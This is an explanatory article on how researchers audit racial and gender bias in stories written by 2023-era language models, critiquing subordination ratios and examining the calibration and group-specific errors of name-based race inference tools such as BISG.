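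These combined ratios mix the effect of race with the effect of gender, so a high ratio is not necessarily evidence of racial bias. Asian men in the classroom stories have a median ratio of 7.70, but ChatGPT 3.5 usually made the star student a girl and the struggling student a boy, whatever their names. Its ratio was 7.8 for Asian boys and 8.3 for White boys. In Llama 2's classroom stories, White boys had the highest ratio of any group of boys, at 19.2, compared with 8.9 for Asian boys and 5.3 for Hispanic boys.

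Comparing groups of the same gender removes most of this problem, but some large differences remain. In Claude 2.0's classroom stories, the skew towards the struggling role was about 14 times as large for Hispanic boys (a ratio of 19.2) as for White boys (1.4).

### Where the figure of 1,308.6 comes from

Shieh and colleagues also report that Hispanic boys in Claude 2.0's classroom stories were 1,308.6 times more likely to be struggling students than star students. This figure, the study's most striking, comes from the same names, stories and model as the ratio of 19.2 but uses a different formula.

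The researchers wanted a measure that gives less weight to ambiguous names. Fractional counting assigns a small part of every John to the Hispanic total, and thousands of Johns among the star students add up to a good many "Hispanic" stars, even if no star has a distinctively Hispanic name. A cut-off would exclude such names, but the researchers considered any single cut-off arbitrary. They therefore tried every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and took the median, which they call the median racialized subordination ratio:

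R_mrs(group, gender) = median over t of [p(group | subordinate, gender, name above t%) ÷ p(group | dominant, gender, name above t%)]

This formula is an improvement because it compares characters of the same gender. But when the cut-off is high, few distinctive names remain in the dominant role, so the ratio depends on a handful of stories.

In the supplement's counts for Claude 2.0, which combine all three settings, common Hispanic male names appear far more often in the subordinate role than in the dominant one, but the ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. Among the model's most common Hispanic names, six male ones are above 80%: Juan, Diego, Luis, Jose, Miguel and Carlos. Together they appear 3,159 times in the subordinate role and 10 times in the dominant role, a ratio of 316. At a cut-off of 86%, only Juan, Luis and Jose remain, with 2,222 subordinate and 5 dominant characters, and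 the ratio rises to 444. At 87%, only Luis remains, with 568 subordinate and 4 dominant characters, and the ratio drops to 142.

For the figure of 1,308.6, the supplement gives a 95% confidence interval from 184 to 9,290. The width of this interval shows how many dominant characters lie behind the ratio. The researchers calculate their intervals on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error of a ratio of two shares is

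√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a and b are the numbers of subordinate and dominant characters with qualifying names, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of characters in each role. If b is 1 and the other three numbers are large, the standard error is almost exactly 1, and the interval runs from the ratio divided by e^1.96, or 7.1, to the ratio multiplied by it. For a ratio of 1,308.6, that gives 184 to 9,290. The ratio therefore appears to be based on a single Hispanic star student. A second one among Claude's 15,000 stories about star and struggling students would have cut the ratio to about 654.

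That single dominant character may not exist, because Shieh and colleagues apply Laplace smoothing when a name never occurs in one of the roles. Smoothing normally adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. They mention it for their chart of individual names, but the medians appear to include it too. In Llama 2's workplace stories, the ratios for Asian men and for Middle Eastern or North African men are both exactly 5.118, with identical intervals. Those intervals fit counts of two subordinate characters and one dominant one, which is what smoothing produces from one subordinate character and no dominant ones.

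The ratio for Black men in the same stories is 2.560. Its interval is consistent with a count of one in each role, dominant and subordinate, which smoothing can produce even when no characters were counted. If the counts are equal, the ratio reflects only that Llama 2's workplace stories had about 2.6 times as many men in dominant roles as in subordinate ones. The result is still counted as a case in which a minority group was subordinated.

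The abstract of the longer version describes the models as "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters. The largest gap for racial omission is much smaller, with Middle Eastern or North African characters appearing in PaLM 2's relationship stories at about a twelfth of the expected rate. For subordination, the supplement lists 120 median ratios for Asian, Black, Hispanic, and Middle Eastern or North African men and women. One is above 1,000, six are above 100, and half are about 4 or lower.

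The bias is more consistent in direction than in size. In the supplement, 101 of the 120 ratios are above 1 (the article counts 104), and 71 of those 101 are statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence is strongest for Hispanic characters, with 25 significant results out of 30, followed by Asian characters with 19, Middle Eastern or North African characters with 14, and Black characters with 13. These tests treat the stories as independent, which is doubtful when a model keeps reusing the same names.

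### Results that do not need a table

Counts of individual names avoid most of these difficulties. The counts below cover the classroom stories of all five models together. The percentages are the name probabilities for the group shown.

| Name | Group | Excelling student, neutral prompt | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Hispanic, 72.3% | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37.3 |
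| Juan | Hispanic, 86.9% | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | Black, 73.4% | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | Black, 86.4% | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African, 71.2% | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Sarah | White, 83.1% | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White, 88.0% | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

The last column is simple to check. For Juan, 2,213 ÷ 12 is 184.4, the ratio Shieh and colleagues report. That ratio also has a small denominator, but 12 stars are a firmer basis than one. Neither number depends on the name–race table.

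The result for Maria also holds in every model. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 produced about four-fifths of the subordinate Marias in the pooled count. But over all three settings, Maria appears in the subordinate role 5.7 times as often as in the dominant role for ChatGPT 3.5, 7.2 times for PaLM 2, 7.8 times for ChatGPT 4, and 17 times for both Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. This is probably the study's most reliable finding about race, although the wording of the prompts may account for part of it.

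Shieh and colleagues also rely on a count in their conference abstract, where they write that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The supplement gives these numbers for all three settings combined, so some of the 1,380 may be patients, employees or partners rather than students.

Amari is the main exception. PaLM 2 wrote all 1,251 stories in which Amari is the star student, and this one name makes its classroom stories appear to favour Black girls strongly. The count is accurate, but it reflects PaLM 2's frequent use of the name more than its treatment of Black characters in general.

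A different table would change the group totals. The Florida data list Liz as 79.9% Hispanic, though many readers would not think of a Liz as Hispanic. Llama 2 gave characters called Liz the dominant role 161 times and the subordinate role 7 times. The table also lists Jones as 60.0% Black, and Claude 2.0 has 135 dominant characters with that name. Jones is presumably a surname here, but the researchers matched it with people whose first name is Jones. In both cases the table probably adds dominant characters to a minority group, so correcting it would make the disparity larger. Other errors move characters between minority groups. For example, Akira counts as 61.5% Black, though most readers would probably expect a Japanese character.

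The stories sometimes confirm the background that a character's name suggests. In one Claude 2.0 story, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, even though Spanish is her native language. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed is a student from Cairo who struggles with English. Shieh and colleagues identify this as the perpetual foreigner stereotype, in which people from a minority group are always seen as coming from somewhere else.

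To reach such judgements, two of the researchers read 24 stories and coded them for three stereotypes. They initially agreed on 75%. Most disagreements arose because their scheme allowed only one stereotype per story, and they reached consensus after changing that. The sample is too small to estimate how common each stereotype is, but the evidence comes from what the text states about a character rather than from the race of Florida voters who share the character's name.

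### Newer models and other designs

All five models date from 2023, so their results may not hold for 2026 models. Developers have since changed how they train models, and a newer model might use more varied names, reverse the pattern or repeat it with different names.

Repeating the audit would be fairly easy. Shieh and colleagues have published all their prompts, the stories and their code. They withheld the fine-tuned extraction model to prevent misuse, and the name probabilities to protect people with rare names. A new team would have to train or choose its own extraction model, but it could now use the Census Bureau's first-name tables in place of the withheld probabilities.

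Stories are not the only output in which models invent people. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, studied what happens when a model has to name the authors of a real academic paper. They gave the titles and publication years of 9,108 papers from eight fields to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the models' answers with the real author lists. Their main error rate is

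(H + U) ÷ (M + H + U)

where M is the number of correct authors, H the number of invented or wrong ones, and U the number of real authors whom the model left out. If a paper has four authors and the model names two of them plus two invented people, the error rate is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The rate exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones.

Zhong and colleagues studied how a paper's prominence affects errors, but lists like these would also suit a name-based audit. An auditor could use the same table to infer race and ethnicity from the invented names and the real authors' names, then compare the totals. The real authors would be a much closer reference for the invented ones than the US population is for a made-up student. The names would also include surnames, which most characters in the stories lack.

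The two sets of shares could match perfectly even if the model replaced every Chinese author with an invented Chinese author, leaving the real ones without any credit. The auditor would therefore also need to report error rates for each group. The selection of papers would matter too. Zhong and colleagues kept only papers in English and removed those whose authors had single-word names, which would exclude many authors from Indonesia, for example. These filters are reasonable in a study of factual errors, but in an audit of ethnicity they would affect what the auditor wants to measure.

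Other researchers avoid name tables by working with stated attributes. *Who Should Be Generated?* uses attributes stated in the outputs, while *Who is feared and who is protected?* specifies the attribute in the prompt. The latter compares scenarios that differ only in whether the migrant is a woman or a man, to see whether one model describes them with different emotions. It also cites earlier work that found people of Global Majority nationalities, broadly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America, under-represented and subordinated in generated text. The 2023 stories show a similar pattern for race.

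## When a name's probability is right: calibration

The group totals in these audits are sums of name probabilities. Shieh and colleagues count each Jamal as 0.734 of a Black character because 73.4% of Florida voters named Jamal identify as Black. A table built from mortgage applications would probably give a much lower figure, and one built from voters across the South would probably give a higher one. Choosing among these figures requires a definition of what makes a probability right.

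### Calibration and accuracy

Name probabilities are calibrated if, among all the people who receive probability q for a group, a share q belongs to that group:

P(R = r | p̂ᵣ = q) = q, for every value of q

Here R is a person's self-reported race, and p̂ᵣ is the probability that the table or classifier assigns to that person belonging to group r. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires the probability to be right for every combination of inputs. If the only input is a name, the probability for each group must equal that group's true share of the people with that name.

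Suppose a table gives a 50% probability of being Black for each of two equally common names, but the true shares are 40% and 60%. Half of the people with these names are Black, so the table meets the looser definition, and its errors cancel out in a population where both names are equally common. If a model uses only one of the names in its stories, the errors don't cancel out. An audit of generated text therefore needs the stricter calibration, at least for the names the model uses most.

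Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of individual guesses that are correct. A table that gave every name the same probability, equal to the group's share of the population, would meet the looser definition but give no information about any particular name. If a table gave 100% for names whose bearers are 90% Hispanic, guesses based on it would be right nine times out of ten, but the Hispanic total for those names would be a ninth too high. An auditor who adds up probabilities can tolerate uncertainty about individuals, but probabilities that are wrong in the same direction will bias the total.

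Even well-calibrated probabilities can also produce wrong group counts if an auditor replaces them with hard labels. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial voter file that labels each person with the most probable group in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as Black than had identified themselves as Black. Miscalibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of that shortfall and the labelling rule for the other 11.9.

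### How to draw a calibration curve

To check calibration, an analyst needs people whose race is known and whose records were not used to build the table. The analyst sorts them into bins by their assigned probability of belonging to a group, then plots the share of people in each bin who belong to the group against the bin's average probability. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Where points fall below the diagonal, the probabilities are too high.

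Here is an invented example with 10,000 people and three bins:

| Average probability of being Black | People | Expected number | Actual number | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 400 | 320 | 4% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 50% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 350 | 70% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two percentages, weighted by the number of people in each bin. In this example it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.8 percentage points, or 0.018. That looks small, even though the probabilities in the top bin are 20 points too high.

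*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports an extreme case from the 1900 US census. Of the records that its method rated about 97% likely to be Japanese, only 73% were. The expected calibration error was still about 0.001, because almost all of the 75.8 million records had a probability near zero. Audits depend heavily on distinctive names like Juan and Hiroshi, which fall at the upper end of the calibration curve, so auditors should look at the whole curve and not only at the average error.

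### Each table fits one population

Even a perfect table is calibrated only for the population it describes. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(r | n) = P(n | r) × P(r) ÷ P(n)

P(n | r) is the share of group r with name n, P(r) is the group's base rate, and P(n) is the share of the whole population with the name. Now take a second population with base rates P′(r), and assume that each group uses names in the same proportions as before, so that P′(n | r) = P(n | r). The first equation gives P(n | r) = P(r | n) × P(n) ÷ P(r). We can substitute this into Bayes' rule for the second population and drop P(n) and P′(n), which are the same for every group. The result is the base-rate correction:

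P′(r | n) ∝ P(r | n) × P′(r) ÷ P(r)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The auditor calculates the right-hand side for each group and divides each result by the total, so the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a name's bearers are 50% Black and 50% White in a population that is 20% Black and 80% White. Now take a population that is 40% Black and 60% White, in which each group uses the name at the same rate as before. Scaling each probability by the change in that group's population share gives 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 1 for Black bearers and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 for White bearers. The probability that a bearer is Black is therefore 1 ÷ 1.375, or about 73%.

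Greengard and Gelman use a correction of this form to adapt BISG from the whole population to registered voters. They multiply each group's probability by that group's registration rate and rescale.

Correcting for base rates isn't always appropriate. Rosenman and colleagues give two alternative conditions for applying their voter-based tables to people who aren't registered. If people with the same name are equally likely to register whatever their race, P(race | name) is the same for registered and unregistered people, so no correction is needed. If people of the same race are equally likely to register whatever their name, P(name | race) is the same instead, and the auditor has to correct for base rates. The two conditions cannot both hold for a name shared by two racial groups whose relative sizes differ between registered and unregistered people.

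When Rosenman and colleagues compared surnames in their tables with the 2010 Census, the probabilities correlated at 0.95 or higher for every group except "Other". The Southern voters in the tables were still slightly more often Black and less often Asian than people with the same surname in the Census, as expected from the South's base rates.

Besides base rates, the mix of names within each racial or ethnic group varies by region and age. Nguyen and Patel account for a larger share of Asian voters in these Southern states than of Asian Americans nationally, probably because more of the region's Asian residents are of Vietnamese or Indian origin. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) reports little overlap between the most popular names of babies born in 2020 and those of everyone living in the country that year. Voter files contain only adults,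 so they may be a poor fit for stories about schoolchildren. If a name is common among Black children and White grandparents, a table built from voter files will overstate the probability that a child with that name in a story is White, and changing the base rates won't fix that.

A table can be calibrated for a whole population but not for groups within it. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that BISG performs well for the population as a whole but loses many of its guarantees when analysts separate people by socioeconomic factors. A table calibrated for all Americans might therefore be miscalibrated for American doctors.

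### Comparing the available first-name tables

The main public sources of self-reported race by first name cover quite different populations. In the table below, the White share for Florida comes from Shieh and colleagues. The other Florida shares, which are for the state's 2020 voter file, come from Greengard and Gelman, as do the national shares in the last row. The Southern shares exclude voters whose race is missing.

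| Source | First names | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | American Indian or Alaska Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida voters, 2017 and 2022 | 447,170 | 63.9% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Mortgage applicants, 2007–2010 | 4,250 | 82.3% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Voters in six Southern states, 2018–2021 | 135,776 | 65.4% | 22.7% | 8.2% | 1.7% | part of "Other" (2.0%) |
| 2020 Census | 53,615 | 57.8% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

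The mortgage table has so many White people partly because White Americans are more likely to own homes. Shieh and colleagues rejected it for this reason. They also rejected the six-state table because it counts American Indians as "Other", and Rosenman and colleagues themselves warn that the table may not be useful for identifying Native American communities. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026), the 2020 table comes from the census itself, whereas the 1990 list of first names relied on a follow-up survey.

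Surname tables can differ widely. In the 2010 Census, 77% of people named Locklear, a surname associated with the Lumbee tribe of North Carolina, fall under "Other", which here includes American Indians, and 19% are White. In the six-state voter table, 4% are "Other" and 80% are White. Persaud, a South Asian or Indo-Caribbean surname, is 52% Asian in the Census but 36% Asian and 42% "Other" among the voters. Rosenman and colleagues list these names because the differences are unusually large. The two sources probably put similar people into different categories, which a base-rate correction can't fix.

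For first names, we can use the correction to estimate how much the base rates alone would matter. Among Florida's voters, 73.4% of Jamals are Black. To estimate the percentage among the mortgage applicants, we treat everyone who isn't Black as one group. The Black term is 0.734 × 4.2 ÷ 13.9 = 0.222, the other term is 0.266 × 95.8 ÷ 86.1 = 0.296, and the corrected probability is 0.222 ÷ 0.518, or 43%. The same calculation gives the other estimates below. Only the Florida figures come from an actual table.

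| Name and group | Florida voters | Mortgage applicants | Six Southern states | 2020 Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal, Black | 73.4% | 43% | 83% | 70% |
| Maria, Hispanic | 72.3% | 47% | 52% | 73% |

Depending on the table an auditor uses, a character called Jamal in the same stories could add less than 0.5 or more than 0.8 to the count of Black characters. The Southern base rates raise the figure for Jamal but lower it for Maria, so no table gives lower figures than the others for every name.

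The published tables differ in the direction these estimates suggest. Rosenman and colleagues found that, for the same first name, the mortgage table gives higher probabilities of being White or Asian, and lower probabilities of being Black, than their own table does. They found no systematic difference for Hispanic first names, and the two sources have similar Hispanic base rates.

They also found that 2.6% of White mortgage applicants are called Michael, compared with 1.7% of White voters, perhaps because the applicants include more men. This violates the assumption that a name is as common among a group's applicants as among its voters. But if men are over-represented to the same degree in every group, the name's frequency rises by the same factor in each, and that factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

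Florida's base rates also affect the audit's results for small groups. Names drawn at random from the state's voters would be counted as about 2.1% Asian and 0.3% American Indian or Alaska Native. Dividing these figures by the national Asian share of 6.1% and the 1.3% that Shieh and colleagues use for American Indians and Alaska Natives gives representation ratios of 0.34 and 0.23. The models did about as well as this random draw, with median ratios of 0.25 to 0.34 for Asian characters and 0.26 to 0.29 for American Indian or Alaska Native characters.

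Part of the measured shortfall must therefore come from the table. The effect is largest for common names like Sarah, whose small Asian share depends heavily on the base rate, and much smaller for distinctive names like Priya. It cannot explain the shortfall of Black characters, because the Black share of Florida's voters is slightly higher than that of the country as a whole.

Every table is weak on rare names. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven voter files per state, so a person who stayed registered throughout counts seven times. The 25 appearances they require for each name could come from as few as four people, and 43% of their first names appear fewer than 50 times. The Florida table combines two years of files and presumably counts many people twice.

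The U.S. Census Bureau lists only names with at least 100 bearers, but it adds random noise to protect privacy, which makes some counts negative. It publishes the complete tables in two versions, one without the negative counts and one for researchers that keeps them. Auditors who add up many names should probably use the research version, because removing negative counts while leaving the positive errors could inflate the totals for small groups.

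### Adjusting BISG to known totals

Greengard and Gelman show how much calibration can improve when an analyst knows some of the totals that the probabilities should add up to. BISG assumes that surname and place of residence are independent given race, which is often false. To correct for this, they use state voter files, which give the number of voters with each surname in each county, and the national Current Population Survey, which provides estimates of the racial make-up of each state's registered voters.

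The method is called raking, and it works as follows:

1. Calculate BISG probabilities for every voter in the state and add them up by race.
2. Compare the totals with the survey. If the probabilities add up to 900,000 Hispanic voters and the survey implies 1.2 million, multiply every Hispanic entry by 4/3, and adjust the other groups in the same way.
3. Rescale the entries for each surname in each county so that they again add up to the number of voters with that surname there.
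4. Repeat the two adjustments until both sets of totals match.

Raking reduced the mean absolute error of the estimated group sizes from 10% to 4% in Florida in 2020. In North Carolina, it reduced the error from 7% to 3% in 2020 and from 5% to 3% in 2010.

Greengard and Gelman also measured calibration directly. They sorted voters by assigned probability and kept a running total of the gap between probability and outcome. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this total, which is the accumulated error over the worst range of probabilities. For Black voters in Florida, the statistic fell from 0.0182 to 0.0029.

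Predictions for individual surnames in individual counties hardly improved, however. Greengard and Gelman measured the error by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares of the six groups, then averaging over voters. The error fell only from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida, and it rose from 0.234 to 0.257 in the state's southwest. Small corrections to millions of probabilities can make the totals accurate while leaving each prediction about as uncertain as before.

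Raking is accurate only if the totals it uses are accurate. In North Carolina in 2020, Hispanic people made up 5.2% of registered voters in the survey and 2.9% in the voter file, where many people had left the question blank. To test the method, Greengard and Gelman drew a sample from the voter file that matched the survey's racial make-up.

An auditor of generated stories has no such totals. The audit is meant to estimate the racial make-up of the characters, so adjusting the probabilities to match an assumed make-up would decide the result in advance.

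### Turning lists of names into probabilities

When no table linking names to race exists, researchers often work from lists of names typical of each group. A language model can now produce these lists in minutes. Chasalow and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for surnames typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. They then trained a neural network to estimate how likely any surname is to belong on each list, based on its resemblance to the surnames already on it. They call this estimate a list score.

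List scores look like race probabilities but aren't calibrated. They depend on which names the list includes and ignore base rates. The Asian list contains Lee, so Lee and similar surnames receive high Asian scores, yet most Florida voters with the surname Lee are White or Black. Only 17% of Florida voters whose surnames are on the Asian list are Asian. Because about 2% of the state's voters are Asian, the share can be this low even if just 4% of other voters have a listed surname.

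ℓBISG, or list-powered BISG, converts the scores into probabilities by using geography. The method groups surnames with similar scores into clusters, then compares how common each cluster is in different areas with the racial make-up of those areas. For cluster b and area g,

P(b | g) = Σ P(b | r) × P(r | g)

where the sum runs over the groups. The analyst can observe how many people in each area have surnames in the cluster, and knows each area's racial make-up from the census. Only P(b | r), the share of each group with a surname in the cluster, is unknown. With enough areas of differing make-up, a regression recovers it.

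Suppose Area 1 is 10% Asian and Area 2 is 50% Asian, and that 5.8% of people in Area 1 and 21% in Area 2 have surnames in a certain cluster. The two equations are

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.058
0.5x + 0.5y = 0.21

Here x is the share of Asian people with a surname in the cluster, and y is the same share among everyone else. The solution is x = 0.40 and y = 0.02. By Bayes' rule, a person with one of these surnames has a 69% chance of being Asian in Area 1 and a 95% chance in Area 2.

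ℓBISG assumes that, within each group, the share of people whose surnames belong to a given cluster is the same in every area. This is weaker than BISG's assumption, which is that the share with each individual surname is the same. If Hispanic residents of one county have mostly Cuban surnames and those of another have mostly Mexican ones, BISG's assumption fails, but ℓBISG's can still hold if both sets of surnames are in the same cluster.

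Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. It was mostly about as well calibrated as standard BISG, although standard BISG had the advantage of the Census surname table. For Black voters, both methods had an expected calibration error of at most about 0.02 in Florida and roughly 0.03 in North Carolina. ℓBISG was also better calibrated than simply asking a language model for the probability of each group, both in the 1900 census and for most of the religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry.

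In Lebanon, the method still overstated some high probabilities. Among voters it rated about 98% likely to be Armenian Orthodox, only 75% were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because the list identifies Armenian surnames but not denominations.

An auditor cannot apply ℓBISG directly to fictional characters, because they don't live in a census area. But the method could produce a name table for a country that has none, if a register gives real people's names and locations. Lists of each group's names, whether from an expert or a language model, are not enough on their own. If the groups' geographic distribution is unknown, ℓBISG can estimate it with the help of such lists, but this assumes that nobody has a name on another group's list and that the lists aren't skewed towards names from particular areas.

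### What calibration can mean for generated names

Every test so far compares probabilities with the recorded race or religion of real people. Characters have no such record, so an auditor has to choose something else to calibrate against.

One option is to calibrate the table to a real population, such as American adults in 2020. The auditor checks the table's probabilities against self-reports from people in that population whose data were not used to build the table. This needs no information about the characters, but it supports only claims about real people who share the characters' names.

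A calibration check should weight each name by how often the model uses it. Sarah and John make up about a quarter of the characters in the audit by Shieh and colleagues, so if the table's White share were 4 points too high for both names, the estimated White share of all characters would be about 1 point too high. A calibration curve for millions of voters could easily hide this error.

Auditors can instead calibrate to readers' perceptions. A name's probability is then right if it equals the share of readers who think a character with that name belongs to the group. The earlier comparison with Gaddis's survey showed that auditors can't assume existing tables meet this standard.

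Calibrating to readers would require a new survey. The auditor would need to show the names, as they appear in the stories, to a random sample of a defined readership and let respondents answer that no race came to mind. The survey should cover the model's most frequent names and include enough readers from each racial group to show where their perceptions differ. The base-rate correction would not help apply the results to another country's readers, because it is based on counts of the people who have each name, and readers' impressions need not change with a group's share of the population.

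The survey would be large but feasible. Estimating a share near 70% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 judgements per name, or about 97,000 for 300 names. Gaddis collected more than that, roughly 158,000 judgements on 200 names.

To save effort, an auditor might survey only some names and fit a curve that converts table probabilities into perceived shares. The curve could be right on average but wrong for particular names. For example, it would give DaQuan and Jabari nearly the same perceived share because it doesn't account for the effect of social class described earlier. Since models reuse a few names heavily, the most frequent names need their own survey data.

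## Which groups the inference gets wrong

A table or classifier can perform well for a whole population and badly for one group within it. This matters for an audit of generated stories because the auditor usually wants to know whether particular groups are missing. If the method fails to recognise Black or American Indian people, the audit will find a shortage of them whatever the model writes. Researchers can measure such failures only on real people who have stated their own race.

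### Error rates among scholars

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics or communication journals between 2015 and 2020. They compared the answers of 19,924 scholars with the predictions of four gender tools and four race tools. They counted a racial label as correct if it was partly right, so their error rates for race are, if anything, too low.

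The race tools were right for between 47% and 86% of the scholars. The most accurate, predictrace, looks up surnames in Census data. It was wrong for 14% of the scholars overall, but its error rates for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars, and for those who described their race as "Other", were between 55% and 80%. Its error rates for White, Chinese, Vietnamese, and Korean scholars were below 10%. The range of 4.6% to 86% that Gautam and colleagues give for the survey's errors seems to combine the error rate of the most popular gender tool (4.6%) with the accuracy of predictrace (86%).

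The tool misclassified most of the Filipino scholars, although its error rate for Asian scholars as a whole was also below 10%. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames that date from colonial rule, so an audit may count a Filipino character called Maria Santos as Hispanic. Nobody will notice this error if the audit reports only a total for Asian characters.

The most popular gender-inference tool, genderize.io, misclassified women at 3.5 times the rate it misclassified men. It was wrong for every non-binary scholar because it only outputs male or female. It also misgendered 43% of Chinese women, partly because English-language databases write Chinese names in the Latin alphabet without tones. For example, 张伟, a man's name, and 张薇, a woman's name, both become Zhang Wei, and more data cannot recover the lost distinction. An auditor of stories can usually avoid this problem by inferring a character's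 gender from pronouns, as Shieh and colleagues did, but there is no equivalent for race.

Error rates also varied within racial groups. They differed by parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, but the article is inconsistent about which direction applies to which group. According to its results section, predictrace made more mistakes for Indian scholars whose parents had not gone to college than for those with a parent who held a PhD, and the reverse was true for Black scholars. Its introduction and discussion give the opposite pattern for both groups. In either case, a single error rate for Black people would be wrong for some of them, and an auditor could not correct a total by applying one correction factor to everyone.

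### Why surnames make Black people look White

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) has the most detailed figures on Black Americans. The researchers drew 19,998 people from North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race: 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, and 2,000 who had chosen another category. They ran several race classifiers on these voters' names. WRU is a software package that implements BISG, and the other three tools in the table below are neural networks that read the letters of a full name. Each percentage is the share of labelled voters in a group whom the tool labelled correctly.

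| Tool | Information used | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU | Surname | 95.7% | 16.7% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| WRU | Surname and county | 85.5% | 54.7% | 78.4% | 59.9% |
| WRU | Surname and neighbourhood | 88.1% | 62.8% | 78.3% | 62.6% |
| ethnicolr | Full name | 95.1% | 37.0% | 81.3% | 51.4% |
| pyethnicity | Full name | 87.7% | 64.1% | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| rethnicity | Full name | 66.3% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 80.5% |

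Using surnames alone, WRU labelled 82.0% of Black voters as White but only 2.3% of White voters as Black, so the errors do not cancel out.

Lockhart and colleagues attribute the overlap between Black and White names to the history of slavery. Enslavement cut most African families off from their own naming traditions, and their descendants came to share English surnames with White families. A surname like Smith or Johnson therefore reveals little about whether a person is Black or White, and the label depends on the base rates. The 2020 Census table has 4.8 White people for every Black person, so a surname has to be nearly five times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans before someone with that name is more likely to be Black than White. Only about one in six Black voters in the North Carolina sample had a surname for which WRU gave Black the highest probability.

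Fractional counting reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. The surname-only probabilities gave Black voters an average 31% chance of being Black, so a thousand Black voters would add about 310 to the Black total.

A developer could truthfully advertise a tool as 80% accurate overall even if it mislabels five out of six Black people. Surname-only WRU was right for 63.5% of the four main groups in this sample, which contains as many Black voters as White ones. When Pipal and colleagues reweighted the results to match the US population, its accuracy rose to 80.1%, but only because White voters counted for more. The share of Black voters it recognised did not change.

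Developers of neural networks can reduce errors for one group by accepting more errors for another. Rethnicity correctly identifies more Black voters than any other tool in the table, apparently because its developer rebalanced the training data to give smaller groups more weight. But it also mislabels a third of White voters, and a third of the people it labels as Black are not Black. This last proportion would be higher in a population with a smaller Black share than this sample.

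Stories mostly provide first names, which distinguish Black from White Americans better than surnames do, but still not well. Pipal and colleagues tested this on 2,000 of the voters with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the Black voters to whom it assigned a race, the model correctly identified 43.1% from the first name alone and 31.7% from the surname alone. An auditor who gives every character a hard label based on first name should therefore expect to mislabel a large share of Black characters if their names resemble those of real Black voters.

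### Errors that follow income

Adding a person's neighbourhood to the inference reduces the overall error but makes the remaining errors depend on where people live. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that BISG is most likely to misclassify racial and ethnic minorities as White if they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas.

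The earlier example of the Smiths shows why. When a Black person called Smith moves from mostly Black Neighbourhood B to mostly White Neighbourhood A, the estimated probability that they are Black falls from 88% to 9%. Richer neighbourhoods in the United States tend to have larger White majorities, so the method tends to give Black people a lower probability of being Black as they become wealthier.

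Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's lowest-income areas and over 65% in its highest-income areas. Each additional $10,000 of median household income was associated with an increase of 3.7 percentage points in the misclassification rate.

Argyle and Barber also trained a second model to correct BISG's output. According to Chalavadi and colleagues, the second model reduced the misclassification of Black people from 33.5% to 23.1%, but it relies on information that only voter files contain.

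Fictional characters have no address, so this error cannot affect an audit of stories, but names also vary with income. A later paper, Dasanaike's *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), classifies voters with language models, which can give less weight to the neighbourhood. This nearly halved the relationship between income and errors for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but did not weaken it for Hispanic voters. Dasanaike attributes this to Hispanic people with White-sounding names being concentrated in wealthier neighbourhoods.

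This could distort comparisons between roles. Suppose a model follows the real-world pattern and gives a Hispanic surgeon a less distinctive name than a Hispanic cleaner. A name–race table would assign the cleaner a high probability of being Hispanic and the surgeon a low one. Adding up these probabilities would make Hispanic characters seem more confined to low-status work than they are. This matters less if the claim is about what readers perceive, because readers may not recognise the surgeon as Hispanic either.

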